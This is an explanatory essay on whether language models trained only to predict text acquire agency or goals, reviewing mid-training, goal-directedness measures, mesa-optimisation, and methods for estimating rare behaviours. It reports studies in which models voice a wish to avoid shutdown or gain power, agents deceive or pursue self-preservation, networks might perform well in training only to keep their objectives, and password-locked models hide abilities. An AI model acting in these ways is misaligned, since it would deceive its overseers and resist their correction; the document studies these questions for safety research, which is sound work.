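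Collecting that many real records would have been too expensive because every search costs money, so the researchers had language models write much of the data. A program gathered recent facts, for example about museum visitors and aircraft orders in Paris, and a model combined them into a question that would be hard to answer without searching. Models also wrote a plan and the first search an agent might make, but nobody ran the search. A further check discarded plans that seemed unlikely to find the needed facts. The data also included records left over from post-training.

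After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the agent scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Su and colleagues list 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. These systems differ in many ways, so the scores alone don't show how much the extra stage contributed. The agent's average score across ten tests rose steadily with the amount of data used in that stage, which is better evidence of the stage's effect.

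This supports the view that ordinary web text leaves something out, but it doesn't show that rewards must supply it, because the extra stage used the same loss as pretraining, on text that the learner did not produce by acting. It also helps explain why 78 examples were enough for Xiao and colleagues. A model that has already learned from many agent records may need only a few more to make good use of what it learned.

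Developers now commonly include such records before post-training begins, in a stage called *mid-training*. GLM-4.5's mid-training data included instructions with responses, reasoning written by another model, and many artificial agent records. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a larger mid-training stage for GLM-4.5's successor, with 1.55 trillion tokens in all and a greater share of agent records towards the end. *TrajLong* (2026) turns agent records into exercises, such as finding evidence in a long history or tracking what has changed. Training on these exercises improved results on twelve agent tests and, in controlled comparisons, worked better than training on the raw records.

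Base models from 2025 and 2026 are poor test cases for what ordinary text can teach. A developer may call a model "base" even though it was trained on billions of tokens of chatbot conversations and agent logs. Even if the developer doesn't deliberately add this data in a mid-training stage, a recent copy of the web will contain some, because people publish their chatbot conversations and their coding agents' work. If such a model uses a command line well, it may be imitating earlier agents that learned through rewards.

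### Ability, or the use of ability?

Later training might also leave a model's skills unchanged and raise only its goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a measure that separates the two:

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result it would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly.

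For example, in one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. A separate test measured their errors in estimating the height of a single block. A simulation then used errors of that size to predict how tall a tower each model should be able to build. Suppose random choices give 15 centimetres, the simulation predicts 18, and the model's towers average 17.1. The model's goal-directedness is its improvement over random choices divided by the predicted improvement, which is 2.1/3, or 0.7.

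In a second task, the model had to split blocks of known heights into two towers as close in height as possible, which requires comparing many arrangements. In a third, it also had to build the towers while a program occasionally replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran these tasks on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three to five blocks.

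Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then built its towers anyway. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. One model did better when told to "really go for it", but still fell well short of its predicted performance.

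These were all post-trained chat models, so the results don't show what pretraining contributes. But they are evidence that post-training, as developers practised it by early 2025, was not enough to make models use everything they could do. It may even have discouraged them from doing so, since Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the results of their own actions. Today's agents may score very differently.

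The measure also assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If it is equally careless on both, its lack of effort will lower its ability score and go undetected. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) follows up Everitt and colleagues' experiment with different methods, combining tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activations. The agent it tested coped well when the researchers changed a task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

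Neither study compared a base model with its reward-trained version. That comparison would test the prediction, from the comment on gwern's post, that a model trained only on recordings is less goal-directed than one trained on its own attempts. If reinforcement learning raised the score on whole tasks but not on their parts, it would mainly have taught the model to use abilities it already had.

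### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would have to control pretraining as well as what comes afterwards. Researchers could pretrain one large model on text from before chatbots were common, after removing any logs of software agents. They would pretrain an otherwise identical model on the same text with modern agent records added. They would then test three versions of each model:

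- the base model in a scaffold, with the best prompts they could find;
- a copy fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks that people had completed by hand;
- a copy with long reinforcement learning in a web browser and on a command line.

The tests would include long tasks and their individual steps, with thousands of attempts at each. After 64 failures in a row, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 4.6%. After 10,000 failures in a row, the highest plausible rate is about 0.03%.

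If ordinary pretraining creates the abilities, the model trained without agent records should sometimes succeed at each step, and a few human demonstrations should make it a fairly good agent. If reinforcement learning creates them, both base models should be unable to do some individual steps, which should become reliable only after that training. If the abilities come from agent records, the model trained on them should be much better than the other before any reinforcement learning.

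Existing experiments meet some of these conditions:

| Study | Does the system act in an environment? | Did it start without post-training? | Did the researchers control the pretraining data? | Did they use rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | No | Yes, for mathematics | No | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhai and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Su and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only the added stage | No |
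| Kobayashi and colleagues | Yes, in simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Su and colleagues came close to running one part of the experiment, because they also gave the same fine-tuning data to models with and without the extra stage. But their starting model may already have learned from agent records, and they didn't test what rewards would have added.

The Google experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues meets all four conditions on a very small scale. Both explanations were partly right in that experiment, since the model learned the subgoals through prediction and their new order through a reward. It is still unclear whether ordinary human writing prepares a model as well as recordings of expert agents do.

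## Could a pure predictor develop goals of its own?

In almost all the experiments described so far, the goal came from outside the model. A user typed it, a photograph showed it, or researchers inserted it into the network's activations. These experiments show what a predictor can learn to do, but not whether a model that has only learned to predict could have preferences that nobody supplied.

A model that predicts agents is easy to mistake for an agent. Predicting a hurricane does not create one, but a model that predicts a blackmailer's next sentence writes part of a blackmail letter. Someone who reads only the letter can't tell whether the threat belongs to a character in the text or reflects the model's own preference.

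### Characters with goals in a model without them

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed thinking of language models as *simulators*. On janus's view, a language model is like the laws of physics, which apply equally to a fox and the rabbit it is chasing, and the people in the model's text are like the animals. The model can write about characters who have goals without needing any goals of its own. Suppose a base model writes a story about a burglar who plans to rob a museum. If burglars in such stories usually get caught, the model will write the guard catching him as readily as it writes his plan.

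Janus saw no reason to expect a model trained to predict text to try to make text easier to predict, improve itself or avoid being switched off. Someone might argue that the model is an agent whose goal is to predict text correctly, which would give it reasons to do all three. Janus's answer was that a model's outputs affect nothing during training, so training never favours a network for the consequences of what it writes.

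In *Janus Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts this view with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older worry about oracles, systems that only answer questions. An oracle that wanted to be right might turn the universe into uniform goo, so that "a uniform goo" would be the correct answer to every question. Alexander responds that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, isn't an agent. He adds that when such a model describes itself as a language model, it is doing the same thing as when it speaks as Darth Vader.

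A character can still do harm. If a scaffold carried out the burglar's commands, the harm to the museum would be much the same whether the goal belonged to the character or the model. If every prompt set up the same burglar, his goal would last as long as somebody ran the system. One critic argued that the simulator view only moves the problem from the model to the character, since a clever enough character could treat the model as part of its surroundings and try to stay in the text. Janus applied the view only to a model that does nothing but predict. Whether training could produce a network with some other objective is a separate question.

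### Networks that are themselves optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines this question. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on a system's structure, not its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

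A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that give a low loss. If the resulting network also performs a search, the whole network is an *inner optimiser*, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer". Its objective can differ from the training algorithm's. In one of their examples, a system is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and its training score would be the same either way. If it learned to search for red things, then in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it might skilfully navigate to a chair instead of a door.

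Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons why training might favour inner optimisers. The first concerns variety. Suppose the training algorithm has P units of effort to spend and the system will face N kinds of situation, each requiring a different strategy. Building an internal search of strength x costs f(x) units. The algorithm has to divide what remains among all N situations, but the internal search is available in full in each one:

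effort applied to each situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, the best strength for a network's internal search depends on how many kinds of situation the network must handle. If producing a search of strength x takes x² units of training effort, and enough effort is available, the best strength is half the number of kinds of situation. It is 1 for two kinds and 10 for twenty. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are questionable, but it explains why varied tasks might favour a network that works things out for itself.

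A search procedure can also be shorter to encode than a long list of answers, just as a method for solving any maze is shorter than the list of turns through a very large one. And because people often act as optimisers, a network that has learned to predict them may be able to reuse what it learned to do its own optimising. All of this applies to a model trained on the web. However, a limit on computation favours habits worked out in advance over search, and transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can do only a limited amount of computation for each token.

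The form of inner optimiser that worried Hubinger and colleagues most would perform well in training solely to keep its objective from being changed, and would pursue that objective later. They argued that a network would do this only if it had an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification would end. A network could get the relevant knowledge from text about machine learning, but it is harder to explain where it would get the lasting objective. Hubinger and colleagues thought such an objective would most plausibly come from a training setup that calls for one, for example because actions in one episode permanently affect later episodes. When a network is trained to predict a fixed dataset, its predictions do not change the data it sees later.

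The paper gave theoretical arguments but no examples, and it focused mostly on reinforcement learning. It expressed confidence that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous inner optimisers.

### How a predictor might come to choose by consequences

Christiano has described how goal-directed computation could arise in a model that only predicts. A model processing a detective novel can do only a limited amount of computation at each word, but what it computes about the butler's alibi in chapter two can help it predict the confession in chapter twenty, if both fit in its context. Since the loss adds up over the whole passage, training favours a network whose early computation helps it predict later words.

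A network could do this with fixed rules, such as always storing times and places. Christiano expects that a very capable network would predict varied text better if it made some of these choices based on their consequences, by estimating which computation would most improve its later predictions. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, would then tend to select such networks. He thinks systems that choose this way would eventually show the failures people worry about, including predicting well for an ulterior purpose.

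| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The network has limited computation and memory, and some uses of them improve prediction more than others | True by design |
| Training teaches the network to store what later predictions need | Observed in small transformers |
| The network chooses what to compute by predicting the consequences of its options | Conjecture |
| It also chooses outputs for their effects on the world | Conjecture |
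| It predicts well in order to avoid being changed | Conjecture |

The largest gap in the argument is between managing computation and having preferences about the world. A chess program also manages its computation, spending more on promising moves, but this doesn't give it preferences about anything outside the game. Christiano himself wrote that nobody had yet seen a concerning example, and conceded that a fully concrete version of the argument would have to describe how billions of parts work together.

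### The optimisers researchers have found

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence that prediction can produce an inner optimiser of any kind, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict artificial sequences. In the simplest type, each item was a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a hidden matrix gave the next item. The matrix changed from one sequence to another, so the network had to estimate it from the earlier items in the sequence.

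A sequence of single numbers shows how this can work. After 1, 2, 4, the network needs a multiplier Φ that fits both steps so far. The squared error is

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)²

Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves from Φ = 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the predicted next number moves to 4, then 6, then 7, approaching the right answer, 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step like this in its activations, without changing its weights.

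Trained networks did almost exactly that. A network with one simplified layer matched one step of gradient descent. In a six-layer version, each attention head, a component that combines information from different positions, had 3,200 learned numbers. Replacing them with a formula containing only 16 numbers caused almost no loss of accuracy. The errors of standard seven-layer transformers closely matched those of a related but faster algorithm after seven steps. The early layers had learned to store each item together with the one before it, which gave the later layers the pairs they needed.

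Training on prediction alone can therefore create an optimisation process that nobody programmed. But its objective is to fit a small temporary model to the sequence so far, which disappears when the sequence ends. The process helps the larger model predict, and has no preferences about anything outside the sequence.

It is also uncertain whether large language models learn from their prompts in this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) criticised earlier studies for training networks explicitly to learn from examples, and for relying on constructed weights that look nothing like those in real models. One construction would require more than 99.99% of certain weights to be zero, far more than in Meta's LLaMA language models. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided the first problem by training networks on plain prediction,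 though still with artificial sequences.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. It makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent, which averages over a batch of examples. But when they reordered eight examples in a prompt for classifying news stories, the output of LLaMa-7B changed. This is evidence against ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every variant. The networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained paired every item with its neighbour, so when a prompt listed questions and answers, they also wrongly paired each answer with the next question. A variant of gradient descent with that flaw would also be sensitive to order.

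Later theory narrows the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces a network that performs one step of gradient descent when the starting items of the sequences meet a certain statistical condition, and that otherwise the network generally does something other than plain gradient descent. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes the idea as a prominent hypothesis. It also cites a finding that giving the examples in a prompt random labels doesn't greatly reduce performance, which suggests that the model may be recognising a familiar task instead of learning a new one.

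Looking ahead is also part of pursuing a goal, and the rhyming experiments found a little of it, even in base models. But a network that prepares for a rhyme is doing what the poets in its training data did, and the outcome it prepares for is a word a few tokens later in the text.

### Does skill at long tasks bring wants with it?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, MIRI's Nate Soares argued that current systems' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact, because long tasks in a surprising world require persisting through obstacles. His argument doesn't depend on what researchers find inside a network.

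Soares also claimed, while admitting that he gave even less argument for it, that a system might pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it towards. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A system with the wrong targets would by then be very good at getting around obstacles, including its developers' attempts to switch it off.

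Christiano replied that this confuses two meanings of "wanting". A system that pursues whatever goal a user types in, as the booking system did, will work around obstacles, but a user can change its goal by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk concern wants that people cannot control or test for. He thought evidence from language models should already have made those who had expected agents somewhat less confident.

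Defenders of Soares answered that a system can still have wants if people can control them, and that control is a separate question. Soares had also argued elsewhere that nobody can get a complete plan for a hard task in advance, because too many surprises are possible. The system has to keep running to reason about each surprise, so calling it an oracle doesn't make it safe. A critic responded that people could ask the system for one action at a time. In a six-month project, a person could judge each hour's work by how promising it looked, and the system might then learn to satisfy the judge without acquiring a six-month goal, though this might also make it less effective.

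The argument has another gap when applied to a pure predictor. It explains why selecting for success at long tasks would produce persistence, but the prediction loss doesn't measure whether a task succeeded. To address this gap, one commenter conjectured that the simplest simulator of a planner must contain something equivalent to a planner. If so, a good enough predictor of engineers contains something that can make engineering plans. It would still plan for whichever engineer the text describes, so the conjecture would explain agentic capability but not preferences that persist across prompts.

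Agents now complete much longer tasks than they did when Soares wrote in 2023, but reinforcement learning may account for their persistence.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even if the system that made it has no goals. Suppose a shaky bank has a 20% chance of failing this month as long as its depositors stay calm. If a widely trusted system publishes a forecast of 20%, they stay calm and the forecast is accurate. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, raising the bank's chance of failure to 99%, so that forecast is accurate too. The 99% forecast has the lower expected loss, about 0.06 compared with 0.50, because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

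Training on an archive does not favour a model for making its own forecasts come true. Old newspapers record which banks failed, and no depositor saw the model's forecasts beforehand, so the model can reduce its loss only by moving its forecasts closer to the record. Once deployed, the model could still start a bank run by accident if depositors saw its forecast.

If developers train the system on the results of its published forecasts, however, and reward it for accuracy, an alarming forecast that causes the bank run it predicts will score higher. Reinforcement learning will then make such forecasts more common. The system would be learning to cause bank runs, although nobody asked for one and the reward depends only on accuracy.

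The effect is less direct if developers only add the new outcomes to the training data. Suppose the model publishes a forecast of 60%, and the resulting fear raises the failure rate to 80%. The retrained model forecasts 80%, which frightens more people, and the forecasts climb towards 99%. A model that began at 20% would stay there. This retraining can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but it doesn't select for the forecast that is easiest to fulfil. Developers add that selection if they test several versions and keep the one whose forecasts prove most accurate in use.

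A slower feedback loop runs through the web. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a great way to explain a formula. Students learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. If the next model has or discovers the computation that produced the explanation, training reinforces that computation because it now predicts the web better. This requires only ordinary prediction. It seems a weak route to goals, because the feedback takes a whole generation of models and competes with everything else people write. It also favours any explanation that spreads, whether or not those explanations serve a common purpose.

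*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with forecasts that influence elections. It suggests, as part of a design for an AI without agency, asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

### What models say they want

A simpler test is to ask a model about its goals. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write many test questions, then gave them to both pretrained models and models trained on human feedback. Larger models more often chose answers that expressed a desire to preserve their goals or gain resources. With more training on human feedback, models also more often chose answers that expressed a desire to avoid being shut down.

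Critics consider such statements weak evidence of goals. Many people and fictional characters would say "I want money", so a good predictor will sometimes say it too. A predictor with goals of its own would instead deviate from accurate prediction in ways that consistently pushed the world in some direction. Suppose that 30% of recorded travel advice recommends a certain railway company, and a model recommends it 45% of the time, in letters, guidebooks and forum posts alike. This would raise the model's average loss on these recommendations by about 0.05, so training would work against the preference. The preference could survive in situations that the training data rarely covers, or in a network that behaves differently during training, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described.

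One researcher who had proposed statements like these as markers of agency agreed that they mostly don't test whether a model is a predictor. But he said they do test which character it is predicting, and that it is useful to know how the answers change between stages of training. A model with no goals of its own can still predict a character who resists shutdown, and a scaffold can carry out that character's commands.

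Researchers have since paid more attention to what systems do. Bengio and colleagues point to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals, such as self-preservation, that their operators had not given them. A system's attempt to avoid being replaced is better evidence of a goal than a statement that it would mind. But the experiments they cite used models that had been through post-training, so the behaviour may have come from rewards, from predicting a character, or both. Testing base models from the same families in the same situations would help separate these explanations, although every prompt that sets up such a situation also suggests a character for the model to predict.

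## Can sampling a model's outputs show that it has no agency?

In 2020, after experimenting with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest base model, Gwern Branwen wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He was warning against the kind of inference researchers would make if they put a base model in a scaffold, asked it to book the trip to Oslo, watched it fail a hundred times in a row, and concluded that learning to predict text had given it no agency.

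Branwen saw many reported failures of GPT-3 disappear when somebody changed the prompt. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the model first scored below chance, but a better prompt raised its score above 70%. It translated French worse after ten worked examples than after only a label introducing the English version, apparently because the examples read like a story to continue. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of the model, collected questions it got wrong, but they had asked them through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly.

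The reasoning behind the slogan is that a correct answer shows that a model can produce it, provided that luck is an unlikely explanation. One correct reply to a yes-or-no question is therefore much weaker evidence of ability than a valid proof of a theorem. A wrong answer shows only that the model failed with a particular prompt, sampling method and number of attempts. To rule out the ability completely, researchers would have to try every prompt, and with about 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens alone. Branwen compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident.

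The sampling method matters because a program that always picks the most likely token never shows the alternatives. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%, the program will print the wrong one every time, even in 10,000 attempts.

A success counts as evidence only if it occurs far more often than chance would allow, since random typing would eventually produce a page of Shakespeare. If people have to read a million outputs to find a good one, they supply much of the ability by selecting it.

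### From knowledge to agency

Branwen's argument about knowledge applies almost unchanged to agentic capability. If booking a trip takes 20 steps, with ten options at each and only one sequence that works, random choices would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. A single completed booking is therefore convincing evidence of ability, unless the prompt contained the plan. A failed booking is weak evidence of inability, because the log of steps may have become too long to fit in the prompt, or the prompt may have read like the start of a story about an incompetent travel agent.

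Goal-directedness is a matter of degree, so one run can't establish or refute it. But sampling measures averages quite well, and it can reveal a low average as easily as a high one. If a model that can compare fares skips the comparison in 900 of 1,000 bookings, it is using little of its ability, at least with those prompts. Researchers still have to measure the model's abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues did.

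Sampling a model's outputs cannot easily show that it has goals of its own. A threatening message may express only the character that the prompt suggested, so researchers would need to see the same preference across many unrelated prompts. It is no easier to show that a model lacks such goals, because the samples may not cover the situations where a goal would affect its answers. If an assistant secretly favoured one railway company, a thousand conversations about recipes would not reveal it.

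### What 10,000 samples can establish

Sampling can't rule out a behaviour, but it can limit how common the behaviour is. If a behaviour has probability p in each independent sample, the probability of missing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which for large n is very close to

p = 3/n

After 10,000 samples without the behaviour, its rate could therefore still be about 3 in 10,000. Much rarer behaviours would probably go unseen in such a test and still be common in a widely used product:

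| True rate | Chance of missing it in 10,000 samples | Expected cases in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 100 |

For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 behaviour even once, researchers would need about 300,000 samples.

Rare events matter more in agents because each task gives them many chances to occur. If an agent takes 1,000 steps per task and goes wrong at one step in 100,000, about 1% of its tasks will include such a step. One odd step can also affect everything after it. In the kettle example, a randomly drawn sentence settled what the customer wanted for the rest of the email. An unlikely sentence in an agent's log could similarly settle its goal for the rest of the task.

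Rare outputs of this kind are easy to find in real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Developers had trained the models to refuse such requests, and the researchers used no tricks to get around the training. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Small tests could also rank models in the wrong order, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples reached about 1,000.

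Some of these cases may be mistakes by the judge, a separate model that decided which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, and each request is sampled 10,000 times, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Olmo's lower figure suggests that this judge was usually more accurate than that, but searching for very rare behaviour requires a judge that makes mistakes even less often than the behaviour occurs.

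The upper bound also applies only to the kind of prompts that researchers sampled. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, in which case more test samples would not show how they behave in ordinary use.

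### Is hidden agency an unfalsifiable claim?

One objection is that no result could ever prove believers in hidden agency wrong if they can blame every failure on the prompt. A rock also fails every test of agency, and people accept that result without looking for a better prompt.

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), a LessWrong post predicting that language models would remain tools, argues that the failures are strong evidence against agency. Ruthenis uses "genuine agency" to mean staying on target when a task has become much more complex than anything the model has memorised, so his argument mainly concerns agentic capability. He points out that people kept building more elaborate scaffolds and saw almost no improvement. He argues that if language models had even a little agency, the crudest AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out.

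When a commenter asked Ruthenis why he thought training does not teach agency, he said it was mostly because agency had not appeared in base models. The instruction "let's think step by step" had improved models' problem-solving almost as soon as people tried it, but nobody had found a similar trick for agency. He saw no reason why agency should need a much larger model, and he would have expected it by GPT-4 if it was going to appear at all. He thought there was about a 20% chance he was wrong, including the possibility that the next simple trick would work.

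The commenter replied that failing to elicit agency from a model did not show that the model hadn't learned it. The commenter argued that step-by-step prompting had never really elicited long reasoning either. A model that reasons well at length tries possibilities, identifies dead ends and avoids similar ones later, sometimes over tens of thousands of tokens. Convincing examples appeared only after developers used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers could then use a thousand of those examples to bring out the same skill in another model. Before then, they lacked the data to test for the skill this way. Similarly, a future model might show agency without help, and researchers might use its records to find that older models had been only a little training away from doing the same.

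The commenter also concluded that an ability nobody can elicit can't take control of what a model does, so a base model with deeply buried agency would not act on it by itself. Anyone who could train the model further might still bring out that ability, which makes the question more urgent for models whose weights are public.

Agents have since become able to complete much longer tasks, so his expectation that they would keep failing outside narrow settings looks too pessimistic. He may still have been right about the base models of 2023, if reinforcement learning created the newer agents' abilities rather than just bringing out abilities the base models already had.

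#### How much repeated failure should change our minds

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Let π be the probability that a model has an ability, as judged before any test, and let d be the probability that the tests would reveal the ability if the model had it. After the tests find nothing, the probability becomes

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose the prior probability π that a model has the ability is 50%. If the tests would reveal the ability in 95% of cases where it exists, finding no sign of it lowers the probability to 5%. If they would reveal it in only 20% of those cases, the probability falls only to 44%. Ruthenis and the commenter disagreed mainly about d, the chance that the tests would reveal the ability if the model had it. Ruthenis thought a crude scaffold would very likely have revealed some sign of agency, and the commenter thought it might well not have.

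Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. If a model has a 50% chance of having an ability, and each test has a 20% chance of revealing it when present, ten independent failures lower the probability that the model has the ability to 10%. But if there is an even chance that all ten tests share a flaw that makes success impossible, such as a scaffold that keeps too little of the log, ten failures lower the probability only to 36%, and further failures with the same scaffold cannot lower it below 33%. Researchers may therefore learn more from one attempt with a different design than from ten thousand more samples with the same one.

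So repeated failure to find agency is evidence against it, and can be strong evidence if researchers have good reason to think their tests would have worked. A claim of hidden agency can also be falsified if it specifies a rate. If a model sought power in at least one in 1,000 ordinary requests, the chance of seeing no case in 10,000 such requests would be at most about 1 in 22,000. No sample can refute the claim that some unknown prompt would bring the behaviour out. But that claim is nearly trivial, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. Any text, including a complete plan for a robbery, could therefore appear eventually, as it could from random typing.

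### Finding rare behaviour with fewer samples

Researchers who can read a model's probabilities don't have to wait for a rare output to appear. Branwen used these probabilities to test whether GPT-3 could learn from examples to tell if a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The model gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability, however many examples he added to the prompt. This is better evidence that GPT-3 couldn't learn the task than a run of wrong answers would be, because even a slight improvement would have shown up in the probabilities. However, the result covers only one way of posing the problem.

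Angell and colleagues found a more general method, which works by making the bad behaviour common and then correcting for having done so. They computed a model's average internal activations on harmful examples and on harmless ones, and added the difference to its activations while it wrote. This produced an altered model that gave harmful answers much more often. The researchers then estimated the original model's rate from k answers by the altered one:

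rate ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x), summed over the sampled answers x

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful answer 95% of the time.

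In experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also used it to estimate how often models flatter users or make things up in reply to harmless questions. But they tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length, and they point out that a capable, badly behaved system might fool the judge. To apply the method to agency, researchers would need examples of the behaviour they fear to push a model towards it. If they push in the wrong direction, they may see few of the cases that matter and get an estimate that is too low.

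#### Forecasting the worst prompt

In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from a few unusual prompts that make bad behaviour likely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of prompts to try to predict how bad the worst prompt in a larger set would be. They measured the probability of the behaviour for each prompt in the small set, then fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger sets.

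If p is the probability that the worst prompt produces the behaviour, −log p follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose p is about 1 in 9 million for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 3,000 for the worst of 1,000, so that −log p halves from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce the behaviour 2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 will produce it 14% of the time. A developer could forecast this before anyone had observed the behaviour.

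Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two of Anthropic's chat models and the corresponding base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which modelled all the prompts together without focusing on the extremes, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the dangerous error because it gives developers a false sense of security.

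They also forecast a behaviour closer to agency. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions that offered two options, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the small set had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The simpler method had larger errors, 0.12 and 0.18 respectively.

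These results suggest that researchers can sometimes learn about behaviour they have not yet seen, and a trend that stays low at the planned scale would be evidence of safety. However, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the prompts in use would resemble those in the test. If a model misbehaved only after a certain date, researchers could not detect this from a small set of prompts without that date. Jones and colleagues also caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended situations. Some of the system prompts may simply have led the model to play a ruthless character.

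### Training a model to show what it can do

A little fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Suppose a developer trains a model to play chess badly unless the prompt contains a password. The model would play weakly in thousands of games without the password, but fine-tuning it on a few good moves might bring the strong play back. Because the developer knows the ability is there, they can also measure how often fine-tuning fails to find it, which gives an estimate of d, the quantity that Ruthenis and the commenter could only guess at. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) used password-locked models to stress-test elicitation methods. Fine-tuning can also raise scores in models that nobody has locked. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it measured how well models control what they write in their reasoning.

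Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a behaviour, by fine-tuning or by searching for prompts, may turn up behaviour so rare that it would never occur in practice. It may also miss behaviour the model can produce, because the search gets stuck or looks in the wrong place.

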